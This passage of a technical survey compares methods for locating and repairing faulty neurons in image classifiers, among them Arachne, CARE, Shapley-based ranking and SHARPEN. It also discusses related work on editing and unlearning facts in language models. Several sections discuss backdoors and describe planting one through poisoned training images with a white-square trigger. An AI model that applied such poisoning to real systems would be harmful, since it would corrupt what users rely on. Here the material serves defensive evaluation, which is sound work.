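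### Where gradients mislead

In the last layer, both of Arachne's criteria include the activation of the neuron that feeds the weight. If that neuron is an inactive ReLU, the weight scores zero on both, so Arachne can't select it. Like counting, Arachne therefore misses a neuron that caused the mistake by failing to respond to a pen stroke. The error term is largest for the digits that the network confuses, which the engineer already knew, so Arachne mostly selects weights that connect strongly active neurons to those digits.

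Unlike a hit spectrum with a threshold of zero, gradient loss also depends on the scale of the activations. The tenfold rescaling of weights described earlier leaves the forward impacts unchanged, but it multiplies the gradient losses of the neuron's outgoing weights by ten, which can change the list.

The most serious weakness of Arachne's localisation is that it ignores passing inputs. When training has converged, the average gradient over the whole training set is close to zero for every weight. Suppose the set has 100 images, and the ten that fail have an average gradient of 0.9 for some weight. The 90 that pass must then average about −0.1. Lowering the weight would help the failing images but slightly harm nine times as many passing ones. A high gradient on the failures alone therefore doesn't show whether a weight is badly trained or a reasonable compromise.

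Later methods compare failing inputs with passing ones. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Arachne that looks for weights that affect failing inputs more than passing ones. I-REPAIR, another method in the study, makes the same comparison with gradients, and engineers can use it when they have only a few examples and no access to the training set.

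Arachne's list of selected weights is likely to change from one run on five images to the next. Sohn and colleagues ran the localisation 30 times for the CIFAR-10 network's most common mistake, taking cats for dogs, with five randomly chosen failures each time. Each run selected 5.43 weights on average, and the roughly 163 selections covered 86 different weights. Random picks from 40,960 weights would almost never coincide, so the repeats show that the method finds some of the same weights again, but each of the 86 was selected only about twice on average. When the five failures could be of any type, about 168 selections covered 145 different weights.

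The difference between the two results also supports analysing one type of mistake at a time, as DeepFault does with classes. A method called DISTRREP localises and repairs each type of misclassification separately, then combines the repairs according to how dangerous each mistake is.

### Combining gradients with counts

Counting and gradients have complementary weaknesses. Counting compares passing and failing inputs but needs many of them, while gradients give an answer from a few failures but ignore the passing inputs. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ArchRepair*, multiply the two together. Their tool first gives every neuron a Tarantula score and then adjusts it:

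```
new score = Tarantula * |g - G| / (largest |g - G| in the network)
```

Here g is the neuron's average gradient on failing inputs, and G is the average over the network. The tool then counts the highest-scoring neurons in each block (a group of neighbouring layers) and selects the block with the most of them.

The adjustment is meant to lower the scores of neurons with small gradients, but the formula scales each score by how far the neuron's gradient is from the average, G. Suppose G is 0.04, the largest distance in the network is 0.06, and three neurons have gradients of 0.10, 0.04 and 0.00. They keep 100%, 0% and 67% of their Tarantula scores, so the neuron with zero gradient keeps a larger share of its score than the one with an average gradient.

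Qi and colleagues found that the adjusted scores were much more stable than plain counts when they changed the number of failing examples. The two rankings also disagreed. In ResNet-18, an image classifier with four main blocks, plain Tarantula scores pointed to the first block and the adjusted scores to the fourth, where repair helped most.

Part of that result may come from the size of the blocks. In the standard design of ResNet-18, the four blocks have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, so the fourth contains 53% of them. Fifty channels chosen at random would include about 27 from that block. The adjusted ranking for CIFAR-10 put 24 of its top 50 there, which is no more than chance. All of the top ten were in the fourth block, which is better evidence, because random choice would produce that only about once in 540 tries. Block size can't explain the result for the larger ResNet-50.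 Its third and fourth blocks have equal numbers of channels, but eight of the top ten neurons were in the third and none in the fourth. Dividing each block's count by its number of channels would correct for block size.

### Unequal error rates

*FairFLRep* adapts Arachne to investigate why a network makes more mistakes on one group of people than on another. It scores last-layer weights separately for the disadvantaged and favoured groups, on both failing and passing inputs.

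The paper illustrates the method with ten people whose gender a network has to predict. The network gets three of five women wrong and one of five men. From these figures the method computes two weighting factors, one for errors and one for correct answers. The published formulas go through expected and observed probabilities, but they reduce to simple ratios:

```
W_neg = women's error rate / men's error rate = 0.6 / 0.2 = 3
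W_pos = men's accuracy / women's accuracy     = 0.8 / 0.4 = 2
```

Each weight then gets this score, once with its gradient losses and once with its forward impacts:

```
score = W_neg * failing women / (1 + failing men)
      - W_pos * passing women / (1 + passing men)
```

Suppose a weight has a gradient loss of 0.6 on failing women, 0.2 on failing men and 0.1 on each passing group. Its score is 3 × 0.6/1.2 − 2 × 0.1/1.1 = 1.32. Swapping the values for failing women and failing men lowers the score to 0.19. The weights to repair are those on the Pareto front of the two scores.

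The 1 in the denominators prevents division by zero, but it makes the comparison between groups depend on the size of the gradients. If all four values are 100 times smaller, the denominators are all close to 1 and the men's values hardly matter. A weight whose value is 0.006 on failing women then scores almost the same whether its value on failing men is 0.002 or 0.006. Dividing all the values by their average before scoring would fix this.

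A different problem arises when the network predicts one attribute, such as gender, and the engineer worries that its errors depend on another, such as race. The formulas for this case define the groups using only correctly classified people. The gradients therefore show which weights affect correct answers in each group, but give little information about which weights contribute to the errors.

### Setting a neuron to a chosen value

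To test a neuron by intervention, the engineer runs the network on an image, replaces that neuron's activation with a chosen value, computes the later layers using that value, and records how the output changes. CARE, one of the methods that You and colleagues compare, uses such interventions to estimate each neuron's causal effect. Its developers designed it for unfairness and for backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants through the training data), but it also works on ordinary misclassifications.

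In the two-neuron network from the earlier worked example, the synthesised input (0.6, 0.5) belongs to class A, whose score is 1.0. The activations are n1 = 0.7 and n2 = 1.1, so class B scores 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 1.1 = 1.01 and wins. Changing one neuron at a time gives these scores for B:

| | Set to 0 | Halved | Unchanged | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 1.36 |
| n2 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 1.01 | 1.67 |

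n2 has the larger effect, but halving either neuron corrects the answer. When the network is nearly undecided, a change to almost any influential neuron will correct it, and so the test blames all of them. To find a neuron that is specifically harmful, the engineer has to make the same change on passing inputs and check that it doesn't create as many errors as it removes.

For a neuron in the last hidden layer, Arachne's forward impact gives the result of one intervention, setting the neuron to 0. Doing this to n1 lowers B's score by 0.35, which is exactly n1's activation times its weight. This shortcut fails in earlier layers because the change can switch later neurons on or off.

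The results of an intervention also depend on the value it assigns to the neuron. If a neuron's activation is between 3 and 5 on every image, setting it to 0 gives the later layers inputs that never occurred in training, and the resulting errors may do little to explain the original mistake. It is safer to use values that the neuron takes on other images.

Interventions require many runs of the network. Testing ten values for each of MNIST_1's 150 neurons on its 340 failing images takes 510,000 runs, compared with 10,000 for counting activations on the whole test set. The running time can grow sharply in larger networks. According to *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, which presents a competing method, CARE took 43 seconds to locate neurons in a VGG13 network for CIFAR-10 images. In a VGG16 network for larger photographs, it took 34,324 seconds (about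 nine and a half hours), and the repair that followed reduced the success rates of three backdoor attacks by less than 2% each.

### Shapley values

Changing one neuron at a time can also miss redundant neurons. If two neurons carry the same information, switching off either one alone has no effect, so both look unimportant. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, address this by considering every combination of neurons. Neuron Shapley (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applies them to the units of a network.

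Let v(S) be the network's accuracy when only the neurons in the set S are switched on. A neuron's marginal contribution to S is the change in accuracy from switching it on as well. Its Shapley value is a weighted average of these contributions over all the sets that don't contain it:

```
value(i) = sum over sets S without i of
           |S|! * (n - |S| - 1)! / n!  *  ( v(S plus i) - v(S) )
```

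Here n is the number of neurons and |S| is the size of the set S. With these weights, if the neurons are switched on one by one in a random order, the Shapley value is the average change in accuracy when neuron i comes on.

Take three neurons, where A and B are duplicates and C does some harm. With none of them, the network guesses and is right 10% of the time. With A, B or both, it is right 70% of the time. C does nothing alone but lowers the accuracy to 64% when A or B is on. There are six possible orders:

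| Order | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +60 | 0 | −6 |
| A, C, B | +60 | 0 | −6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | +60 | −6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | +60 | −6 |
| C, A, B | +54 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | +54 | 0 |
| Average | +29 | +29 | −4 |

The three averages add up to 54 percentage points, the difference between the full network's 64% accuracy and the 10% from guessing. The Shapley values show that A and B matter, and the negative value for C marks it as a source of errors. Switching off one neuron at a time would miss the importance of A and B, because accuracy stays at 64% when only one of them is off, but removing both would ruin the network.

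The averaging also has a disadvantage, because it includes networks that nobody will use, in which A and B are both off. As a result, C's Shapley value is only −4, although C lowers the real network's accuracy by six percentage points. The simple intervention gives the more relevant number for an engineer deciding whether to switch off C alone.

If v is overall accuracy, the ranking finds neurons that hurt the network in general. To find the neurons behind one kind of mistake, we should choose a v that measures that mistake, such as the share of 4s that the network misclassifies as 9s.

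The exact calculation is infeasible for real networks. MNIST_1 has 150 hidden neurons, which gives 2¹⁵⁰ (about 10⁴⁵) sets. The usual shortcut is to draw random orders of the neurons and average the changes. Each order for MNIST_1 takes 151 evaluations, and each evaluation runs all the chosen images. The changes from neuron A vary between 0 and 60 with a standard deviation of about 29, so reducing the standard error of its value to one percentage point takes around 850 random orders. C's changes vary much less, so eight orders are enough.

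A program can reduce the computation in two ways. It can start with the full network and switch neurons off, instead of switching them on. It can then stop once accuracy drops to the level of guessing, because switching off the rest will hardly change it. It can also stop sampling neurons that are clearly inside or outside the top k and use the remaining runs for those near the cut-off. The method still needs far more computation than a hit spectrum.

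### Comparing a network with a clean version of itself

SHARPEN, the method in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, avoids sampling by using Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values in one backward pass. Deep SHAP uses the whole difference between an input and reference inputs, while an ordinary gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a ReLU neuron's weighted sum is −0.2 on the failing input and 0.6 on the reference. Its activation falls from 0.6 to 0 as the sum falls by 0.8, so Deep SHAP passes back a factor of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The ordinary gradient on the failing input is 0 because the neuron is inactive there.

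SHARPEN computes these contributions twice for the same failing input, once in the faulty network and once in a clean version of it:

```
neuron score = |contribution in faulty network - contribution in clean network|
layer score  = average of the neuron scores in the layer
```

The program first picks the layers with the highest scores, then the highest-scoring neurons within them. In a convolutional layer, it traces a high-scoring activation back to its filter, and then to the weights in that filter that contributed most. It calculates each weight's contribution by multiplying the weight by its input, which is the same as Arachne's forward impact.

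Because SHARPEN uses the absolute difference, it can find neurons that have stopped responding. In a case study of a backdoored VGG16 network, one suspicious channel responded strongly to the image's main object before the attack and only weakly afterwards. A hit spectrum would tend to give such a channel a low score.

The localisation took between 4 and 12 seconds on three networks, including the VGG16 network that took CARE nine and a half hours. Repairs based on it reduced the success of backdoor attacks on VGG13 by 98.73% on average, with an average accuracy loss of 0.95%. They reduced the success of adversarial attacks by 95.00% and 99.80% on two networks, and a measure of unfairness by 78.05% on average. Repairing randomly chosen neurons did much worse. The largest accuracy loss was 11.3%, for one of the backdoors in VGG16.

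These results don't show that SHARPEN can localise ordinary misclassifications, because the method needs a clean network for comparison. For the backdoor experiments, the researchers trained a normal network for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and then for ten more with poisoned images added, so each neuron in the faulty network had an exact counterpart in the clean one. An engineer who discovers a backdoor rarely has the clean network, and one who does could go back to using it. The paper describes the comparison of two networks only for backdoors, and doesn't explain what replaces the clean network for adversarial examples or unfairness.

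Although an ordinary classifier has never had a version without errors, an earlier version may have correctly classified an image that the current one gets wrong. NeuRecover, another method in the study by You and colleagues, searches the training history for such a version and compares it with the current one to decide which weights to change. This works only for errors that appeared during training, and only if somebody saved the intermediate versions. Retraining the same design from scratch can't replace a missing version, because the neurons of two separately trained networks don't correspond.

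MODE, the older method that chooses inputs for retraining, also works by comparison. Qi and colleagues say it compares the states of the hidden layers to find the neurons to retrain.

### Choosing a method

Counting is still the simplest place to start, since it needs only one run per image and no gradients. An engineer can also shortlist neurons with a fast method and then test them with a slower one. Testing ten values for each of 20 shortlisted neurons in MNIST_1 takes 68,000 runs on the failing images, compared with 510,000 for all the neurons. But the shortlist will leave out any neuron the fast method can't detect, so it is worth adding some neurons that are unusually inactive on the failing images.

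All of these methods need to know which inputs fail, which for misclassifications means having labels. The table lists what else they need.

| Method | What it ranks | What it needs besides labels | When to choose it over counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arachne | Weights in the last layer | Gradients on failing inputs | There are only a few failures, and the engineer plans to change weights directly |
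| ArchRepair | Blocks of layers | Activation counts and gradients | The engineer can retrain or redesign a whole block |
| FairFLRep | Weights in the last layer | Gradients, and the group each person belongs to | The network makes more errors on one group than on another |
| CARE | Neurons | Interventions on each neuron | The network is small, and the engineer needs to know what a neuron causes |
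| Neuron Shapley | Neurons or channels | Interventions on many combinations of neurons | Several neurons may duplicate each other |
| SHARPEN | Layers, then neurons or filters | A backward pass, and a clean version of the same network | Later training introduced the fault |
| MODE | Neurons | Hidden-layer states, and more inputs for retraining | The engineer has spare data and intends to retrain |

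## Checking whether the ranked neurons cause the errors

All of these methods end with a list of suspicious neurons or weights, and an engineer needs to know whether the items on the list cause the network's mistakes. Eniser and colleagues base their answer on DeepFault's synthesised inputs. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some neurons are active more often on failing inputs than on passing ones.
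2. When DeepFault alters passing images to excite those neurons, the network misclassifies many of them.
3. Exciting randomly chosen neurons causes fewer errors.
4. The suspicious neurons are therefore partly responsible for the network's poor performance, and their weights need more training.

The experiments support the first three steps, at least for Tarantula and Ochiai, but the fourth doesn't follow from them.

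### Influence and blame

Suppose a neuron in MNIST_1 detects closed loops at the top of a digit without error. Its outgoing weights favour 9 over 4, as they should. Increasing its activation on an image of a 4 makes the network more likely to answer 9, so the neuron passes DeepFault's test even though nothing is wrong with it. Any neuron that the network uses to tell classes apart has this kind of influence.

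The test also measures different errors from the ones that need explaining. MNIST_1 misclassifies about 340 test images, but DeepFault alters images that the network classifies correctly. Eniser and colleagues didn't check whether damping the suspicious neurons would correct any of the 340 errors. Even a network with no errors on its test set would probably misclassify some altered images, and exciting some of its neurons would produce more of these errors than exciting others.

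The results on CIFAR-10 fit the argument badly. Exciting the neurons that Tarantula selected caused many errors, so Eniser and colleagues conclude that those neurons are "actually suspicious". D* used the same failures and the same counts, yet exciting its neurons caused no more errors than exciting random ones. Eniser and colleagues attribute this to D* choosing neurons in early layers. If so, the number of new errors can depend more on a neuron's position than on its connection with the natural errors, which makes it a poor measure of that connection.

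The only control in these experiments was random neurons. A useful second control would have been a standard attack with the same perturbation limit, such as FGSM or projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats FGSM in small steps and pulls the image back within the limit after each one. If FGSM with a limit of 0.1 made MNIST_1 misclassify 90 of 100 images, DeepFault's 84 errors from exciting Ochiai's top neuron would mostly show that the network is easy to fool. Eniser and colleagues left such attacks to future work. Recording the suspicious neurons' activations on the FGSM images would also help. If the network misclassifies those images without the neurons becoming more active, it doesn't need them to make errors.

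### What the random control shows

DeepFault's results on MNIST are good evidence against these objections. Its ranking uses only natural errors. It counts activations and doesn't use gradients or outgoing weights, so it has no direct information about which neurons influence the answer. Yet exciting the top-ranked neuron usually caused many more errors than exciting a random neuron from a similar layer. The natural errors must therefore carry some information about how to mislead the network.

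One plausible explanation is that the natural and synthesised errors end in the same wrong class. When the network mistakes some 9s for 4s, those images activate neurons that support the answer 4. These neurons get high scores in the ranking for 9, and exciting them pushes other 9s towards 4. If this is right, the ranking is useful for finding which classes a network tends to confuse. But the neurons could still be working properly, since a 9 with an open top looks like a 4.

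The random neurons may also have been active more or less often than the suspicious ones. Inactive neurons are harder to excite, so this difference could bias the comparison against Tarantula, which favours neurons that are seldom active on passing images, or towards D*, which can favour neurons that are active on nearly every image.

An advantage over random components can even disappear with a better intervention. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads (units that pass information between words). They selected the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to those heads' outputs made the model more truthful, while doing the same with 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ for the difference).

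Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible change for each group of heads. With these changes, random heads were often as effective as the selected ones, and both groups did about as well as training that wasn't restricted to particular heads. To check whether 16 heads gave the training too much freedom, they tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were as effective on their own, and none of those five was especially good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

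The original vector came from the same activation statistics used to select the 16 heads, so it probably suited those heads better than it suited random heads. DeepFault's averaging of gradients may favour the suspicious neurons in a similar way. A fairer comparison would be to find the most damaging change each group of neurons can produce within the same limits. DeepFault might still have an advantage in this test, particularly for single neurons.

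### A test on natural errors

It is more direct to change the suspicious neurons' activations and see what happens to natural errors that played no part in the ranking. An engineer could do this as follows:

1. Split the labelled images into two halves, with the same share of each class's failures in both. Rank the neurons using only the first half.
2. Choose the intervention before looking at the second half. It might set the neurons to zero, halve their activations or fix them at their average over passing images.
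3. Run the second half with and without the intervention. Count the errors it corrects and the correct answers it loses.
4. Do the same with a few hundred random groups of neurons, matched to the suspicious ones for layer and activity.
5. Swap the two halves, repeat the procedure and add up the counts.

The failures are split because a ranking based on a dozen of them can reflect quirks of those images. Ablating the neurons on the same images would then make the ranking look better than it is. Splitting leaves fewer failures for each ranking, but swapping the halves and repeating the test means each failure is still used once for testing.

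The engineer should match the random control neurons on how often they are active on passing images and on the average size of their activations. The engineer should not also match on failing images, because that would select controls nearly as suspicious as the neurons under test.

DeepFault lists suspicious neurons separately for each class. In a test, the engineer knows that an image is a 9 and could switch off the suspicious neurons for 9 on that image alone. In deployment, the correct label isn't known in advance. The engineer should therefore switch off those neurons on every image and count the correct answers lost across all ten digits.

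Patching has a similar problem. It replaces a neuron's activation with its value on another image, such as a correctly classified 9. Activations in the last hidden layer contain a lot of information about the digit, so patching almost any large group of neurons from that 9 may change the network's answer to 9. Patching random neurons from the same layer, using the same source image, shows how much of the effect comes from copying this information.

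**All numbers in the following table are invented** to illustrate how to read the results. The second half of the data contains 100 misclassified 9s and 5,000 correctly classified images of all digits. The figures for random neurons are averages over 200 matched groups.

| Ten neurons | Change | 9s corrected (of 100) | Correct answers lost (of 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | Switched off | 24 | 61 |
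| Random | Switched off | 9 | 55 |
| Suspicious | Halved | 19 | 8 |
| Random | Halved | 4 | 7 |

Suppose also that 95% of the random groups corrected between 3 and 16 errors when switched off, and between 1 and 8 when halved. Both results for the suspicious neurons are well above these ranges, so their activity contributes more to the network's mistakes on 9s than that of similar neurons. If switching them off had corrected only 12 errors, the ranking would have done no better than random selection, even though the network would have made 12 fewer mistakes on 9s.

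Switching off the suspicious neurons corrects 24 errors but causes 61 new ones, a net increase of 37, so the network evidently depends on these neurons. Halving their activations corrects 19 errors and causes only 8, which suggests that the neurons respond too strongly, at least on some images. An experimenter who counted only the corrected errors would wrongly prefer switching the neurons off.

Good results on this test would support the claim that changing the neurons' activations changes the errors. They wouldn't show whether the neurons' own weights are badly trained, because damping a neuron can correct the answer even when the fault is a wrong signal from an earlier layer.

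### Planting a fault in a known place

An engineer can get around the lack of a known answer by deliberately putting a fault into the network. For example, to create a backdoor, the engineer adds a small white square to the corner of some training images, labels them all as 7, and trains the network on them. The network should then classify any image with the square as a 7. The images with squares serve as failing inputs, and the same images without squares serve as passing ones.

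Even when the cause of an ordinary backdoor is known, its location isn't, because training can spread it over the whole network. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* reports that attack success drops after SHARPEN's repairs. This shows that the repairs work, but not that SHARPEN found the neurons the attack had changed.

The engineer could also control where the backdoor is by freezing all of MNIST_1's weights except those of five neurons before training on the altered images. If the backdoor works, the changes that caused it must be in those five. A random list of ten out of 150 neurons would contain 5 × 10/150 = 0.33 of them on average, so a ranking that puts four or five in its top ten does far better than chance. Neurons in later layers may also rank high because they respond to the five.

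*LACUNA* (2026) describes a test of this kind for language models. It concerns unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. Before training begins, the test sets where the model will store that knowledge. The paper explains that other standards are circular because they use one attribution method to locate the knowledge and then score a second method against that answer. This measures only whether the two methods agree, and both could be wrong.

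Another useful test is to plant a fault by disabling neurons. An engineer could set all the incoming weights of five neurons to zero and treat the newly misclassified images as failing inputs. DeepFault is certain to miss this fault, because the five neurons are never active and so get the lowest possible score. Comparing the damaged network with the original would reveal them immediately.

Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones. The white square is the same in every failing image, while natural errors come from many kinds of untidy handwriting. A method that fails to find a planted fault is unlikely to do better on natural errors, but a method that succeeds may still not work on natural errors.

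### Repair as evidence

A repair goes further than ablation because it changes the weights. If new values for the selected weights correct errors without causing others, this supports the training claim that the old values were bad. Sohn and colleagues tested how much Arachne's localisation, which combines gradient loss and forward impact, contributes to its repairs. They used three under-trained networks that classify clothing, traffic signs and CIFAR-10 photographs. In each run, Arachne tried to correct one misclassified training image by changing only the selected weights.

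Arachne searches for new values with particle swarm optimisation, which keeps 100 candidate sets of values and repeatedly moves each one towards the best set it has reached and the best set any candidate has reached. A set's score rises when the network classifies the failing image correctly, and falls when the network does worse on 200 images it previously got right.

With full localisation, Arachne corrected the image in 19 of 30 runs on traffic signs, 11 on CIFAR-10 and 6 on clothing. When Sohn and colleagues chose weights by gradient loss alone, it succeeded in 10 runs on traffic signs and 7 on CIFAR-10. With random weights, it never succeeded on any network. Full localisation led to slightly lower accuracy than gradient loss alone. On clothing, average test accuracy was 83.91% before the repair attempts, and afterwards it was 83.79% with full localisation and 83.94% with gradient loss.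 On the other two networks, the methods differed by 0.01 percentage points.

Sohn and colleagues conclude that localisation is necessary for repair, but their comparison seems unfair to the simpler methods. By their description, the gradient-only and random methods each select as many weights as there are images to correct, which is one here. Full localisation selects the Pareto front of 20 candidates, which probably contained three or four weights. If the two criteria are unrelated, the front of n candidates has 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n members on average, which is 3.6 for 20 candidates. For 100 candidates it is 5.2, close to the average of 5.43 that Arachne selected in the experiment on cats and dogs. Some of full localisation's advantage may therefore come from changing more weights.

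A single random weight was unlikely to correct a mistake anyway. Each weight in the last layer feeds one output, and only two outputs matter for a given mistake (the right label and the network's wrong answer). The traffic-sign network has 43 outputs, so at most 2/43, or 4.7%, of its last-layer weights could correct the answer for a given image. Thirty random picks would include 1.4 such weights on average, and fewer if weights from inactive neurons are excluded. A more informative control would randomly pick as many weights as Arachne does, but only from those that connect active neurons to the two relevant outputs.

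The side effects of a repair can also help show whether the original weights were faulty. After Arachne repaired the CIFAR-10 network to stop it misclassifying cats as dogs, this error became 27.5% less common on the training images and 21.3% less common on the test images. But the repaired network also misclassified more dogs as cats, and its overall test accuracy stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of the original. The repair seems mainly to have moved the boundary between cats and dogs. That can be worthwhile if one error is more harmful than the other, but it is weak evidence that the old weights were faulty.

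### How neuron-level repairs compare with retraining

You and colleagues compared 16 methods of correcting trained networks on five image datasets, using the same division of the data for all of them. Six methods change the whole network, usually by retraining it, two change particular layers and eight change particular neurons or weights. These are the averages for each type:

| What the method changes | Errors corrected | Relative change in accuracy | Test images newly misclassified |
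|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Layers | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Neurons or weights | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

Only 11 of 63 combinations of method and dataset corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and ten of those 11 involved methods that change the whole network. GenMuNN is the method in the study most similar to DeepFault, since it uses spectrum analysis to decide which weights to change. It corrected no errors on four of the five datasets.

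The study's percentages for Arachne can be turned into approximate numbers of test images:

| Dataset | Layers in the network | Errors before repair | Errors corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 105 | 13 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 42 | 689 | 37 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10S | 69 | 3,446 | 148 | 163 |
| ImageNet | 249 | 7,075 | 24 | 28 |

CIFAR-10S is a version of CIFAR-10 with both colour and grey images, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On all four datasets, Arachne created at least as many errors as it corrected. On ImageNet it corrected about one error in 300.

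Methods that change the whole network also did worse on larger networks. Apricot, which trains many copies of the network on parts of the data and uses them to adjust its weights, corrected over 70% of the errors on MNIST but only 2.62% on CIFAR-10S. On ImageNet it reduced accuracy by more than 10%. Apricot took nearly 14 hours on MNIST, while Arachne took 72 seconds.

These results are evidence against the idea that most errors come from a few badly trained neurons that an engineer can find and correct. They don't disprove it, because the study compares complete methods and doesn't separate the choice of weights from how each method changes them. GenMuNN, for example, allows only small changes, so it may have selected suitable weights and changed them too little. Separating the two would require running each repair method on its own selection and on a random selection of the same size from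 the same layers.

### Whether localisation shows where to edit

Engineers usually assume that the best place to correct a behaviour is the place that produces it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on facts in GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights. They located each fact with causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns. If it rises to 0.462, restoring those layers has recovered half of the lost probability, so they seem to carry much of the information.

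Hase and colleagues then used an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of one layer to make the model state a chosen falsehood. They edited 652 facts at each of nine layers. If localisation is a good guide to where to edit, edits should work best at the layers where tracing finds the fact. At layer 6, where ROME edits are usually made, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8%.

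ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain and may limit what this test shows. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Their explanation is that a model builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute.

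The same could happen in an image classifier. Suppose a second-layer neuron in MNIST_1 fails to detect the gap at the top of some 4s, and the network classifies them as 9s. Changing a few weights in the last layer might correct those images without touching that neuron. The repair's success would be weak evidence of where the mistake began, and even a correct diagnosis might not identify the easiest place to make a repair.

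Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the success of an edit depends on how the components to edit are located. They edited facts in three language models, such as which sport an athlete plays. Like Hase and colleagues, they found that methods which trace effects on the model's output are a poor guide to where to edit, often giving results no better than changing the whole model. They had more success editing the layers that look up a fact about the athlete before other components turn it into an answer. They found these layers by training simple classifiers to read the athlete's sport from each layer's activations, then choosing the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly.

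The advantage of these layers appeared mainly in harder tests. Edits there held up better when Guo and colleagues asked about the same fact in a multiple-choice question, and when they retrained the model on half of the original facts and checked whether the other half came back. The controls included random selections of the same number of weights. For image classifiers, the equivalent would be to check a repair on new photographs of the same kind, and again after further training, as well as on the images that guided it.

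More recent work on unlearning is also divided. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) studies removing a person's identity from models that handle both text and images. It combines causal tracing with weight-transplant tests and reports that the layers it finds are important for removing one identity without damaging others. *LACUNA*, however, cites a 2025 finding that successful unlearning doesn't depend on targeting the weights that localisation selects.

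*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) tests separately whether a method can locate a fact and whether that location shows where to intervene. The researchers planted synthetic facts in known parts of Qwen2.5-7B, either in its original weights (the backbone) or in a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter). Their method correctly identified the location in 17 of 18 pairs. They then tried to remove 36 facts by changing either the adapter or the backbone. Changing the adapter worked better for 35 of the 36, regardless of where the fact was stored. Locating the facts accurately therefore didn't help in choosing where to intervene, since the fact's location matched the better place in only 17 of the 36 cases.

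Localisation may add less than expected in ordinary software too, where faults do have locations. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) had language models repair programs, and compared edits at the suspected location with equally large edits at an unrelated one. Its main analysis found no clear difference. When the models instead wrote a new solution without being given a location, they succeeded in 10.1% of attempts, compared with 4.4% for edits at the suspected location. A comparable test for a neuron ranking would compare targeted repair with retraining, using the same computing time and failing images for both, and count the errors each one corrects and creates.

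## Judging whether the generated inputs are useful tests

A ranking that fails to find the cause of a network's mistakes could still produce good tests. Altering images to excite the top-ranked neurons of MNIST_1 made it misclassify up to 84 of 100 images, and an engineer who only wants to know where the network fails may not care how those neurons were ranked. But the number of misclassified images is a poor measure of their value. A failing input is useful if its original label is still correct, something like it could occur in use, it differs from the failures the engineer already has, and it helps to explain or correct the network's mistakes.

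### How small pixel changes fall short

DeepFault assumes that a perturbed image keeps its original label. This is reasonable for most digits, since the perturbation limit keeps bright strokes bright and the background nearly black. But many small changes can add up to a visible one. Some handwritten 4s are already hard to tell from 9s, and a faint grey line across the top of such a 4 may be enough for a person to read it as a 9.

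Such images are also very unlikely to occur by accident. Suppose a neuron's activation depends equally strongly on all 784 pixels, positively on some and negatively on others. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that increases the activation raises it by 784 × 0.1 = 78.4 units, where one unit is the effect of changing a single pixel from 0 to 1. If each pixel instead changes by 0.1 in a random direction, like noise from a poor scanner, most of the effects cancel, and the typical result is √784 × 0.1 = 2.8 units. The noise's effect would have to be 28 standard deviations above its average to match that of the deliberate change. But an attacker can produce such an image on purpose. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, therefore consider pixel-level tools more relevant to security testing than to testing whether a system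 works in normal use.

Many of the failures may also share a cause. With k = 1, DeepFault generates its 100 images for MNIST_1 by exciting at most ten neurons, one per class, so the 84 failures may reflect ten or fewer weaknesses. They are also hard to learn from, because the change is a slight alteration to hundreds of pixels rather than something easy to name, such as a thick pen or a slanted stroke.

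### DeepFault in a later comparison

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepFault with three other tools. DeepHunter changes pixels, brightness and geometry to activate more of the network, while AdvGAN and SINVAD use generative models, which learn to produce images resembling their training data. For each dataset, each tool started from ten groups of 100 correctly classified images. The table shows the share of starting images that led to at least one misclassification, along with LPIPS, which measures how different two images look by comparing their features in an image-recognition network (lower means more alike).

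| Tool | MNIST failures | MNIST LPIPS | CIFAR-10 failures | CIFAR-10 LPIPS | ImageNet failures | ImageNet LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFault | 1.0% | 0.17 | 90.0% | 0.61 | 42.6% | 0.44 |
| DeepHunter | 71.4% | 0.45 | 72.0% | 0.23 | 34.0% | 0.22 |
| AdvGAN | 99.1% | 0.12 | 83.8% | 0.29 | 32.0% | 0.30 |
| SINVAD | 89.0% | 0.29 | 52.3% | 0.56 | 100.0% | 0.94 |

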